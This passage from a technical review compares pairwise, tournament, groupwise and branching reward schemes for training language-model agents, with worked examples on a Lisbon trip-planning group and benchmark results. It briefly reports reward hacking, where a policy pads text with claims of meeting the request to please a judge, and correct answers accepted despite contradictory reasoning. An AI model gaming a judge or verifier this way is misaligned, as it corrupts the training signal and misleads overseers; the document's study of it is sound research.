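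Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this loses resolution. If A and B both beat the anchor, their order depends on scores from two separate judge calls, which brings back a milder form of the calibration problem that pairwise comparison was meant to avoid. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) instead uses a randomly chosen attempt as the anchor and compares it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 14 judge calls for eight attempts. It argues that a shared anchor gives more consistent rewards than a similar number of random pairs.

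Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, use only the verdicts. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO), picks a random attempt from the group as the anchor. An attempt gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the anchor in every vote the judge casts, and −1 otherwise, with no further normalisation. Because the anchor comes from the current policy, it improves as the policy does. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) compares each answer with a fixed reference answer instead.

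A single draw of the anchor can be misleading. If D is the anchor, A, B and C all get +1. If A is the anchor, B, C and D all get −1, so a good plan gets the same reward as the one without a lift. These errors cancel over many draws. When every pair has a clear winner, an attempt's average reward over all possible anchors is $2w_i-1$. B beats two of its three rivals, so its average is 1/3. BRPO therefore estimates the same thing as win rates over all pairs, with fewer comparisons and more noise. It also includes a form of dynamic sampling, DAPO's method of filtering groups, which may remove some of the draws where the anchor wins or loses every comparison.

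Jia and colleagues say the advantages average zero without normalisation, but that is true only if every pair has a winner. If the judge's votes on a pair conflict, the attempt being scored gets −1, whichever of the two is the anchor. If the votes conflict on a fifth of pairs, the average advantage would be −0.2.

They report that creative writing improved more steadily than with GRPO and a conventional scorer, and that the model did less reward hacking, such as adding long explanations of how well its text meets the request. But their pairwise judge writes principles and a critique before it scores the two texts, and the conventional scorer doesn't. The experiment changed the judge, the format and the algorithm at the same time.

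The remaining schemes spread the comparisons across the group. Swiss rounds match attempts that have the same record so far. Eight attempts need three rounds of four comparisons each. If no rematches or tied comparisons disrupt the pairings, one attempt finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. *ArenaRL* separates attempts with equal records by adding up the wins of each attempt's opponents, so an attempt's rank depends partly on which opponents it was matched with.

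Double elimination removes an attempt after its second loss, so one mistaken verdict can't eliminate a good attempt. But *ArenaRL* pairs the attempts at random at the start, so strong ones may still meet early and eliminate each other.

Seeded single elimination uses an anchor to arrange the draw. For eight attempts, it works as follows:

1. The judge compares the anchor with each of the other seven attempts, and the scores give a provisional ranking.
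2. The first seed plays the eighth, the second plays the seventh, the third plays the sixth and the fourth plays the fifth.
3. The four winners play two semi-finals, and the winners of those play a final. This takes seven more comparisons.
4. The winner of the final ranks first and the loser second. The semi-final losers take the next two places and the first-round losers the last four, with accumulated scores deciding the order within each tier.

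With four attempts this takes six comparisons, as many as comparing every pair. For sixteen it takes 30 instead of 120.

The scheme depends on good seeding. If the best two attempts meet in the first round, the second-best can finish no higher than fifth. *ArenaRL* converts ranks to rewards with

$$r_i = 1-\frac{\text{Rank}_i}{K-1},$$

where the best attempt has rank 0. In a group of eight, the unlucky attempt's reward would fall from 0.86 to 0.43. Its GRPO advantage would fall from 1.09 to −0.22, so training would discourage the second-best attempt in the group.

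### ArenaRL's training results

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Open-Travel, their set of Chinese travel-planning tasks. The judge reads the request and both attempts' reasoning, tool calls and final answers. It grades the process and the answer separately, with the process counting for 60% of each attempt's score. It then repeats the comparison with the attempts in the opposite order, and each attempt's two scores are added. Suppose A gets 8.2 and B gets 8.0 when A comes first, but A gets 7.7 and B gets 8.3 when B comes first. The totals are 15.9 for A and 16.3 for B, so B wins.

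The test has 250 tasks, each with a stored attempt by a strong commercial model. Two judges compare the trained agent's attempt with the stored one, and the result is the share of untied comparisons that the agent wins. With groups of eight in training, the five schemes gave these mean win rates:

| Training | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start only | none | 16.4% |
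| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Every scheme improved on the supervised start by more than 11 points. The differences between the schemes are less certain, because a win rate near 30% on 250 tasks has a standard error of almost three points, before counting variation between training runs. Seeded single elimination did better than all pairs on two of the five kinds of task and worse on three. The results are consistent with the claim that seeded single elimination sacrifices little, but they measure how well the trained agents performed, not how accurately each scheme ranked the attempts. They also don't isolate the benefit of seeding, because the table doesn't include unseeded single elimination.

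*ArenaRL*'s main result is a win rate of 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO with absolute scores. The same seeded scheme reached only 32.5% in the comparison of schemes because those experiments used groups of eight attempts, while the main experiment used sixteen. When Zhang and colleagues varied the group size, the win rate rose from 20.8% with two attempts to 41.8% with sixteen. They attribute the rise to wider exploration, since larger groups are more likely to contain an excellent attempt. Doubling the group from eight to sixteen added 9.3 points, more than the 5.1 points between the best and worst pairing schemes. The paper gives no separate group size for the baselines, so GRPO presumably used sixteen as well.

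The rating format may not explain all of the large 25-point gap, because the two judges also received different material. They used the same model and rubrics, but the GRPO baseline's judge received only the final answers, while *ArenaRL*'s also received the reasoning and tool calls. In the Lisbon group, a judge given only the itineraries can't detect that C's agent never looked up the opening hours, whichever rating format it uses. The test judges graded the process too, so *ArenaRL* trained its agent on something the test rewarded but the baseline's judge never received.

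The amount of judging also differed. With sixteen attempts and both presentation orders, each attempt appears in 7.5 judge calls on average. If the baseline scored each attempt once, some of the gap could come from averaging out noise, which repeated absolute scores can also do. Two further experiments would help separate these effects. One would give complete attempts absolute scores with the same number of readings, and the other would compare final answers alone in pairs.

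On three public writing benchmarks, *ArenaRL* averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. These benchmarks score the finished text, so a test that rewards the process can't explain the difference. However, *ArenaRL*'s training judge still considered the model's reasoning as well as its text, giving the reasoning 40% of the weight.

On research tasks, *ArenaRL*'s agent produced a valid answer in 99% of cases, compared with 17% for GRPO and 32% for the supervised model that training started from. Many of the failures occurred because agents ran out of context, the text a model can take in at once. The valid-answer rate depends less on a judge's preferences than a win rate does, so this is strong evidence that *ArenaRL*'s training helped. The comparison has the same confound, though, because a judge that is shown redundant searches can penalise them before they fill the context. *ArenaRL*'s win rate of 64.3%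 on valid answers, against GRPO's 25.2%, is harder to interpret because GRPO's figure is based on only about 17 of the 100 tasks.

Relative rewards can also help a policy that starts out very weak. In one experiment on Open-Travel, Zhang and colleagues skipped the supervised stage. They reported results for one kind of task, finding nearby places, on which the score rose from 0 to 71% after 160 steps.

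Zhang and colleagues compared the test judges' verdicts with human ones and found 73.9% agreement. They take this as evidence that the agent didn't merely learn its training judge's preferences. The agreement does show that the verdicts broadly match human preferences, but Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges. If the verdicts that differed from human ones tended to favour habits that Qwen3-Max rewards, the win rate would overstate the improvement. Separate results for the other test judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, would be more informative, as would human comparisons of *ArenaRL*'s attempts with GRPO's.

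### Choosing criteria after reading both attempts

A later system from some of the researchers behind *Writing-Zero* allows a closer comparison of formats. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge write a new rubric for each pair. The judge lists the important differences between the two replies, then chooses weighted criteria that address them, following a fixed set of general principles. For each criterion it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average

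$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For example, plans C and D tied at 0.73 under the absolute rubric. Both meet the budget and have manageable days, so the comparison leaves out those two criteria. C is much better on step-free access (weight 3), which scores 2. It is somewhat worse on checking opening hours (weight 2) and on tram times (weight 1), which score −1 each. The result is $(6-2-1)/6 = 0.5$ in C's favour. If the only verdicts were better (1) and worse (−1), the result would be $(3-2-1)/6 = 0$, and the plans would tie again.

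During training, the system compares each reply with an anchor from its group, as BRPO does, and uses the graded result as the reward. It adds or subtracts points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A relative reward can therefore include absolute tests, which matters if every attempt in a group exceeds the budget.

Jia and colleagues also built an absolute version, which scores one reply at a time, using the same judge model and general principles. Across four benchmarks of agreement with preference labels, the pairwise version was 89.4% accurate and the absolute version 86.1%. The gap was 6.1 points on a set of Chinese preferences and only 0.7 on a benchmark of harder reasoning. These benchmarks measure how well a judge picks the better reply, which suits a pairwise judge, but a judge needs the same ability to order a group.

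Another of their experiments suggests where the gain comes from. On one benchmark, the absolute version scored 86.1 and the full pairwise system 90.7. The pairwise score fell to 86.2 when the judge had to write its rubric before seeing either reply, and to 88.9 when it saw both replies but didn't list their differences. If the judge in the first of these tests still compared the two replies, then comparison under preset criteria was hardly better than absolute scoring, and the benefit came from choosing the criteria after reading both replies. That isn't possible with a rubric that a developer writes once and stores for each task.

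The advantage carried over to training but was smaller than *ArenaRL*'s. With the same policy and training data, the average over five benchmarks was 71.3 with the pairwise system, 69.4 with its absolute version and 68.4 with a conventional scorer. The pairwise system beat the absolute version on four benchmarks, by up to five points, and was 0.4 points behind on the fifth, a test of emotional intelligence. This comparison is better evidence about the format than *ArenaRL*'s 25-point gap, because the judge and its principles stayed the same. However, it comes from one policy, and Jia and colleagues leave multi-turn, tool-using agents to future work.

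## Ranking the whole group in one judgment

In the *Open Rubric System* experiments, comparing replies in pairs helped mostly because the judge chose its criteria after reading both. A judge that reads the whole group can choose criteria after reading every attempt. Given all four Lisbon plans, it can see that all meet the budget and only D books a hotel without a lift, so it can concentrate on access. It can also hold every plan to the same standard. Separate calls don't guarantee this, since a judge might count missing tram times against A when comparing it with B, but overlook them in C when comparing it with D.

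Ranking a group of eight attempts takes one judgment instead of eight separate scores or 28 pairwise comparisons. The resulting order, like a set of scores, can't contain a cycle.

A capable judge may lose little accuracy by ranking the whole group at once. In Wang and colleagues' *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o ranked six replies to the same prompt and agreed with human raters on 86.8% of the pairs where the raters were unanimous. On the same data, its accuracy was between 80% and 84% when it scored each reply separately and between 85% and 88% when it compared two at a time. Asking it to compare every pair before ranking the replies lowered its accuracy to 83.7%. Wang and colleagues recommend joint ranking as an efficient alternative to pairwise comparison for large judges, and scoring replies separately for small ones.

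Under GRPO, some mistakes in the order do far more harm than others. *GRRM* (2026), which presents a reward model that rates groups of translations, therefore goes too far in arguing that any such mistake misleads the update. Reading the group together is most useful if it prevents mistakes like swapping C and D.

### Strict orders, ties and joint scores

A judge that has read the whole group can order the attempts strictly, order them with ties, or give each one a number. All three can be called "ranking", but they lead to different rewards. The table shows the GRPO advantages for the Lisbon group when the judge makes no mistakes and a tie counts as half a win.

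| Output | What the judge returns | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | A, B, C, D | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Order with ties | A, B and C tied, then D | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Joint scores | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.19 | −1.67 |

The joint scores give the correct advantages. The order with ties contains less information than the strict order, but its advantages are closer to the correct ones, with a mean squared error of 0.07 instead of 0.17. The strict order makes the small gaps between A, B and C as wide as the gap between C and D. Ties let the judge avoid this without estimating the size of any gap.

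Joint scores can express both ties and gaps, but unlike absolute scores, they depend on the other plans in the prompt. A judge might give C 0.7 next to D and 0.4 next to three better plans, so a developer can't safely store the score or use it to detect that a whole group failed. The judge may also spread four nearly equal plans across the scale just because it was asked to tell them apart.

### A model of how judges order a list

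The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole orderings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best attempt, removes it, picks the best of those that remain, and so on. If attempt $i$ has strength $\theta_i$, the probability of the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K$ is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{\theta_{i_k}}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{\theta_{i_m}}}.$$

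Each factor is the chance of picking one attempt from those still in the list. With two attempts, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose the Lisbon plans again have strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 2. The judge picks A first with probability 0.665, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.730, then C over D with probability 0.993. The probability of the correct order is the product of these, about 0.48. The order B, A, C, D has a probability of about 0.21. A judge following this model would get the full order wrong more than half the time but put D last in about 99% of cases.

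The model also covers partial rankings. If the judge ranks only the top three of eight attempts, the probability of that ranking is the product of the first three choice probabilities. If the judge names only the best and the worst, the probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that fit. With A best and D worst, two orders fit, and the total is about 0.66.

Partial rankings require fewer decisions, but they leave many attempts tied. In a group of eight, naming only the best and worst attempts gives them advantages of 2 and −2, and the other six get 0. Naming the top three in order gives them advantages of 1.75, 1.25 and 0.75, and the other five get −0.75 each, so training discourages the fourth-best attempt as much as the worst.

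Using the model for rewards raises two difficulties. First, a single ranking can't determine the strengths, because widening the gaps between them always makes the observed order more probable. A developer can fit strengths to repeated rankings, or train a scorer on rankings of many groups, but with only one ranking of one group, the developer has to set the spacing between strengths by convention.

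The other difficulty is that Plackett–Luce assumes the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever else is in the list. A judge that picks its criteria after reading the whole group may violate this. Suppose B's hotel has slightly better access than A's. The judge may give access little weight until it sees that D's hotel has no lift, and then prefer B to A. Letting the group influence the criteria is also one of the reasons for judging attempts together.

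### RULER

OpenPipe's *RULER* (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) uses joint scores to train agents. It works as follows:

1. The policy makes several attempts at the same task.
2. RULER removes repeated copies of any beginning that the attempts share, such as identical instructions.
3. A judge receives all the attempts in one prompt, along with the agent's instructions, from which it works out the goal.
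4. The judge gives each attempt an explanation and a score from 0 to 1 for how well it achieved the goal.
5. GRPO uses these scores directly as rewards.

In OpenPipe's example, the judge rates three replies to a request for a joke about computers. A joke about computers crashing at parties gets 0.9, a simple pun gets 0.5, and a fact about the colour of the sky gets 0.1. The GRPO advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

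The gaps between scores matter to GRPO as well as their order, although OpenPipe says that only the relative rankings matter. If the pun had scored 0.85, the order would be the same, but its advantage would be 0.64 instead of 0. RULER therefore depends on the judge to get the gaps roughly right. As in the *Open Rubric System*, a developer can also add a reward computed separately for each attempt.

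The documentation recommends four to eight attempts per group and warns that very large groups "can confuse the judge", but it also suggests making the group larger as one way to fix inconsistent rankings. Both could be good advice, since a judge with only two or three attempts has little to compare, but OpenPipe gives no measurements to support either. Limiting groups to eight could be a disadvantage, since *ArenaRL*, which judged its attempts in pairs, gained 9.3 points by going from eight attempts to sixteen. A developer could split sixteen attempts between two joint calls, but a 0.7 from one call might not mean the same as a 0.7 from the other. Including one or two attempts in both calls would give some indication of how much the standards differ.

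RULER's reported results come from its developer, OpenPipe. An OpenPipe co-founder, posting as kcorbitt, described experiments on four production tasks in *Show HN*, a launch post on Hacker News. Small models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four tasks. They also beat models trained with hand-written reward functions on three, though OpenPipe describes the margin as slight in its documentation.

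These results suggest that a general-purpose judge can replace a reward function designed for each task. They don't show that reading the attempts together helped, because the only alternatives tested were prompting and hand-written rewards. Testing the format would require training a second set of models with the same judge scoring each attempt alone. When a reader asked about order bias, kcorbitt replied that RULER did nothing to reduce it, and suggested measuring it by averaging the scores at each position over many runs.

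### Ranking only the attempts that pass a test

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), a different team from the one behind *Writing-Zero*, compare joint and separate judging more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images. A verifier can check the final answers, but not whether the reasoning supports them. In one example, the model's reasoning concludes that X is −11, but it then answers 10. The verifier accepts this because 10 is correct.

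Their method, Groupwise Ranking Reward, has the judge rank only the attempts that pass the verifier. The policy makes eight attempts at a question, and a single call shows the judge all those with correct answers. The judge sorts them into tiers, placing attempts in the same tier if their reasoning is equally good. If $n$ attempts passed, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}c_i}{n-1},$$

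where $b_i$ is the number of passing attempts in lower tiers and $c_i$ is the number of others in the same tier. This is the win rate that the attempt would have if the judge had compared every pair and agreed with its own ranking. The method then subtracts the mean score of the passing attempts, which is always 0.5, and adds the result to the verifier's reward of 1. A failed attempt gets 0 in total. If fewer than two attempts pass, there is no ranking reward.

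Suppose four of the eight attempts pass. The judge puts A in the top tier, B and C in the second, and D in the third. The calculation is then:

| Attempt | Score | Ranking reward | Total reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four failed attempts | none | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |

With the verifier alone, all four correct attempts would get an advantage of 1. The ranking moves reward from D to A without changing the average for correct attempts. A correct attempt always gets at least 0.5, so the judge can't rank it below a wrong one. When more than half the attempts pass, an attempt alone in the bottom tier gets a negative advantage. When all eight pass, only the ranking provides a signal.

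Jia and colleagues compared several rewards on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using the same policy and training data. Their main measure is reliability-conditioned accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly with reasoning that, according to another language model, supports the answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
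| Verifier alone | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Verifier and separate scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Verifier and group ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training on the verifier alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but hardly any of that gain came with sound reasoning. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at about 51% early in training and then fell. Scoring each attempt's reasoning separately added 4.9 points over the verifier alone, and ranking the group added another 2.4. A model trained to mark individual reasoning steps reached 46.8%, no better than the verifier.

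Group ranking led on four of the five benchmarks. It was 7 points ahead of separate scores on WeMath, a set of mathematics questions, but only 1.3 points ahead on average across the other four. Most of its additional benefit was higher accuracy, as it hardly reduced the share of correct answers with inconsistent reasoning, which was 1.5% under separate scores and 1.2% under group ranking.

The two judges used the same model, but only the prompt for group ranking included the correct answer. The rewards for wrong answers also differed. Under separate scoring, a wrong answer with polished reasoning could earn up to 1 point, as much as a correct answer whose reasoning scored 0, while group ranking gives wrong answers nothing. A closer test would show both judges the correct answer, restrict both to the attempts that passed, and centre the separate scores in the same way.

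Jia and colleagues tried three other ways of turning the tiers into rewards, including evenly spaced values and exponentially decreasing ones. Reliability-conditioned accuracy ranged from 53.2% to 54.7%, and they conclude that the gain comes from group comparison, not the conversion. The worst conversion still beat separate scores, but only by about 0.9 points, so the choice of conversion accounts for more than half of the 2.4-point lead.

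### Whether lower variance means a better signal

Jia and colleagues also argue that group ranking produces more stable rewards. They ran each judging method four times on the same eight attempts at each of 500 questions. The average variance of an attempt's reward over the four runs was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with group ranking, about 38% lower.

This doesn't establish that group ranking has a better ratio of signal to noise. The signal depends on how much the attempts' rewards differ within their range, which is 0 to 1 for separate scores and −0.5 to 0.5 for ranking. A judge that put every attempt in one tier would give the same rewards each time, with zero variance and no signal. But the reduction may also understate the benefit of ranking. A strict order of eight attempts always gives their rewards a variance of about 0.107, whereas separate scores that cluster around 0.8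 might have a variance of only 0.01, less than the noise.

Failed attempts also complicate the comparison, because their ranking reward is zero in every run. If the average variance includes them, as the description of the experiment suggests, they lower it regardless of how consistent the judge is. In that case, if fewer than about 62% of the attempts passed, the variance among those the judge ranked would be higher than 0.026. It would be more informative to have both methods rate the same passing attempts, convert the results to GRPO advantages, and measure how much the advantages change between runs.

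It is unclear how far the training results apply to agents. The attempts were written reasoning about images, with no tool calls or replies from an environment, and the judge couldn't see the images. The method also depends on a verifier, and a budget check would pass all four Lisbon plans, so the judge alone would have to tell the plans apart.

### Long attempts and long lists

A joint judge has to fit all the attempts in its context window. If each Lisbon run takes 20,000 tokens, most of them search results, eight runs take 160,000 and sixteen take 320,000. A judge comparing two at a time has to fit only 40,000. Removing the shared beginning frees little room if the runs split after the first search. Shortening the tool output would free more, but it might remove the evidence that C's agent never looked up the opening hours.

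Even when everything fits, the ranking can depend on where each attempt appears in the input. *Ranked by Position* (2026) studied language models that rank films for a user. It moved one film through every position in the input list while keeping the other films the same. For films that didn't suit the user, the average output rank differed by about three places between the best and worst input positions. Films ranked highest in early to middle input positions and lower at the start and end. In a group of eight attempts, a shift of three places could turn a positive advantage into a negative one.

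Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly chose earlier options as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were evenly spread. Numbering the options in reverse showed that this was mainly due to their order, not a preference for low numbers. The preference for early options persisted even though patterns of attention varied widely, which suggests that it isn't simply a result of models paying less attention to late items. Some of these lists had 160 options, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a group of eight.

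How much this harms training depends on how the developer orders the attempts. If the order is unrelated to the attempts' content, a preference for early positions adds noise to the reward without pushing the policy toward any particular behavior. But if the developer lists attempts in the order they finish, the same preference rewards the policy for finishing quickly.

Order bias is harder to cancel in a list than in a pair, where two calls are enough, one for each order. With eight attempts, putting each one in every position once takes eight calls, as many as scoring them separately. Reversing the list once wouldn't balance a preference for early-middle positions, since the first attempt would move to last, which is also a poor position.

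Balancing the positions may not be enough either. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), another study of recommendations, separates a model's average preference for certain positions from the stability of its judgments. It found that evening out the average doesn't necessarily stop the model from reversing its ranking of two items when the list order changes. The measurement that kcorbitt proposed for RULER could therefore miss part of the problem, because a judge might give the same average score at every position and still prefer B to C in one arrangement and C to B in another.

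Repeating a judgment with the attempts in the same order wouldn't reveal a judge's preference for certain positions. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles that shows a judge all the candidate solutions together and repeats the judgment three times without shuffling them. The three runs could agree because the judge favors the same position each time, and the paper suggests shuffling the candidates between runs to measure the effect.

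## Comparing continuations from a shared starting point

Plans B and C in the Lisbon group differ in their searches, hotels, museums and tram times. A judge that prefers B can't easily tell which of those choices made it better, and GRPO gives every step of B the same advantage anyway. In a branch-point comparison, the developer saves an attempt after step ten, just before the agent chooses a hotel, and the policy continues from there several times. If one of these continuations, called siblings, ends in a better plan than another, the cause must lie after step ten.

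Chatbot developers used a simple version of this format before they trained agents. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual first stage of training on human preferences, in which annotators say which of two candidate outputs they prefer. In a dialogue, the conversation so far is the shared prefix, and the two candidate replies are the continuations. Unlike a reply, which is useful in itself, an agent's search for hotels is useful only for what the agent does with the results.

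### Luck that comes from the beginning

The case for comparing siblings rests on splitting the variance of the reward in two. If $R$ is an attempt's reward and $X$ its first ten steps, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[R \mid X]).$$

The first term is the variance among attempts with the same beginning, and the second is the variance between beginnings. Suppose half of the policy's attempts begin well and succeed with probability 0.9, while the other half begin badly and succeed with probability 0.1. Half of all attempts succeed, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance among attempts with the same beginning is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the remaining 0.16 is the variance between beginnings.

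Suppose the learner is comparing a hotel near the station with one by the river. The difference in reward between two separate attempts has a variance of 0.5, most of which comes from factors other than the choice of hotel. Between two siblings, the variance is 0.18. Estimating the effect of the hotel equally well would therefore take almost three times as many pairs of separate attempts as pairs of siblings.

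The beginning accounts for 64% of the variance in this example, but somewhat less in real training runs. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this share in 512 trees of branching attempts at questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The beginning accounted for 39% of the variance when attempts shared their first step and 59% when they shared their first four, although the second figure is uncertain (interval 41% to 77%).

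The learner needs the variance between beginnings to evaluate the opening steps, and that variance is noise only when the learner is studying a later choice. The most valuable lesson in the example is that one beginning succeeds nine times as often as the other. The learner can't learn this by comparing siblings from a single beginning, so a developer also has to branch earlier or compare attempts that began differently.

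Sharing a beginning also saves computation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives the computation for $K$ siblings as $C_p + KC_c$, where $C_p$ is the computation for the shared part and $C_c$ is that for each continuation. Separate attempts would take $K(C_p + C_c)$. Eight thirty-step Lisbon runs take 240 steps, but eight siblings that split after step ten take 170. A judge also has less to read if it reads the first ten steps only once, as it does when RULER removes repeated beginnings.

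### Judging the next step or the finished continuation

A rater can compare two continuations as soon as they diverge, after one step each, or wait until both have finished. Judging a single step takes little reading, and the agent doesn't have to complete either attempt, but the rater has to predict how well the policy will do from there.

A case that Fu and colleagues recorded shows how hard this prediction can be. The question asked in which part of Brooklyn a guest drummer on an album grew up. Three siblings had already identified him as Peter Criss, and each made one more search, using these queries:

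| Query | What the agent found | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Brooklyn - Peter Criss" | A crime film set in Brownsville | Brownsville (wrong) |
| "Brooklyn section Brooklyn, Peter Criss" | A biography that mentions Williamsburg | Williamsburg (correct) |
| "Brooklyn neighborhood Brooklyn Peter Criss" | General pages about Brooklyn | Park Slope (wrong) |

Nobody could reliably pick the best of these queries by reading them, but a rater could have picked it after seeing the search results, before the agent answered. For tool-using agents, comparing continuations just after the environment replies may therefore provide much of the important information without finishing every run.

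Rating finished continuations replaces the prediction with evidence, but the results also depend on luck after the choice. Suppose the policy completes the trip three times from the station hotel, with qualities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and three times from the river hotel, with qualities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The station hotel is better on average, at 0.7 against 0.6. A rater who saw only the second run from each would prefer the river hotel, even if the station run scored 0.4 only because the agent later planned a museum visit for a Monday, when the museum was closed. *EgoVine* (2026), which trains a planner on branching experience drawn from videos, averages the completed outcomes of each choice, including failures, and compares the averages at the same decision. It checks the outcomes automatically.

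Finished outcomes are sometimes worse evidence than human judgments of individual steps. Yang and colleagues describe how researchers first paid people to label each step of mathematical solutions, then replaced many of those labels with estimates made by completing the solution repeatedly. A later study found that the estimates were often worse than the human labels. But a mathematician can check whether a step is valid before seeing the answer, which isn't possible with a search query.

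### How Tree-GRPO grows and scores a tree

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present Tree-GRPO, which applies branching to agents that search for answers. Each branch starts at the end of a complete step, after the agent has reasoned, called a tool and received the reply. The method builds its group as follows:

1. The policy makes $M$ separate attempts at a question, and each becomes the trunk of a tree.
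2. The method picks $N$ steps at random from each tree, leaving out the final answers.
3. The policy continues from each of those steps to a new answer, which adds a branch to the tree.
4. The method can repeat the second and third steps $L$ times, and the final group contains $M(LN+1)$ attempts.

A branch from a random point starts, on average, halfway through an attempt, so it takes about half as much compute as a new attempt. Two trunks with two branches each give six attempts for roughly the compute of four full ones.

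GRPO then normalises each reward twice, once against the other attempts in the same tree and once against all the attempts at the question. The sum is the attempt's advantage. Suppose two of the three attempts in the first tree succeed and all three in the second fail:

| Attempts | Reward | Within the tree | Across all trees | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree, two successes | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
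| First tree, one failure | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Second tree, three failures | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The update discourages the failure in the first tree three times as strongly as those in the second, because both of its siblings succeeded from the same beginning. The steps that all three attempts in a tree share receive all three advantages. If the attempts are equally long, the within-tree parts cancel, leaving 2.12 for the first tree's beginning and −2.12 for the second's. Comparisons across trees therefore train the steps before the first branch point, while comparisons within a tree train the steps after a branch point.

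Ji and colleagues relate the within-tree comparison to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. They assume that each branch point has one winning continuation, with probability $p$, and one losing continuation. The update is then

$$p(1-p)\left[\nabla\log p - \nabla\log(1-p)\right].$$

Applying DPO to individual steps gives the same bracketed term with a different weight in front. The whole expression simplifies to $\nabla p$, the direction that makes success more likely. This also holds for a group that starts at the beginning of the task, so the step-level preferences that come automatically with branching are less specific to trees than they seem. The tree adds more places from which to make the comparison.

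### What branching gained

Ji and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers require facts from several pages. They compared separate attempts with trees that each had two added branches. They measured the budget in complete attempts, counting both tokens and tool calls. The figures are the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four benchmarks.

| Budget per question | Separate attempts | Trees |
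|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| About 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| About 8 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| About 16 | 33.9 | 36.1 |

At the smallest budget, the model trained on separate attempts hardly learned to search more than once. With four or more attempts, the gain was 2 to 5 points, and trees with more branches did slightly better at the two larger budgets, scoring 36.4 and 37.3. On questions that need only one search, the gain at a budget of four was just 1.9 points, as expected when there are few places to branch.

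Part of the improvement comes from having more attempts. With a budget of four, trees scored 33.8, 2 points above separate attempts, when the advantages used only comparisons across all attempts. Adding within-tree comparisons gained another 3 points. Training collapsed with within-tree comparisons alone, because three attempts were too few for a reliable baseline. With a budget of eight and six branches per tree, within-tree comparisons worked on their own, and adding them to comparisons across all attempts again gained 3 points.

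Those 3 points are the best evidence here for comparing siblings, but more than half of them come from Bamboogle, a benchmark of only 125 questions. At a budget of four, the score there rose from 36.8 to 43.2, or eight more correct answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain from within-tree comparisons was 1.8 points at a budget of four and 1.3 at eight.

Fu and colleagues report a less favourable result for Tree-GRPO. On the same four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% with Tree-GRPO and 44.5% with ordinary GRPO. Ji and colleagues had found a gain of 1.4 points from Tree-GRPO with a model of the same family and size. Ordinary GRPO also scored 8 points higher in Fu and colleagues' experiments than in Ji and colleagues', partly because Fu and colleagues weight the benchmarks by their number of questions, so the setups differed too. The benefit of random branching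 may depend on the rest of the training setup.

All of these rewards came from a program that compared the agent's answer with a stored one. The experiments therefore test whether branching helps the learner when the outcomes are known, not whether a person or a judge can compare siblings accurately.

### Crediting steps without branching

ArenaFlow uses a judge to credit individual steps, but it doesn't branch. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, start from ArenaRL's seeded tournament between complete attempts. In each comparison, the judge also lists the pivotal steps, those that did most to help the winner. The method gives a step more credit if the judge named it in a later round, where the opponents are stronger, and scales the credit so that the attempt's most credited step gets 1. If attempt $i$ has advantage $A_i$ and its step $k$ has credit $g_i^k$, the step's advantage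 is

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\,g_i^k.$$

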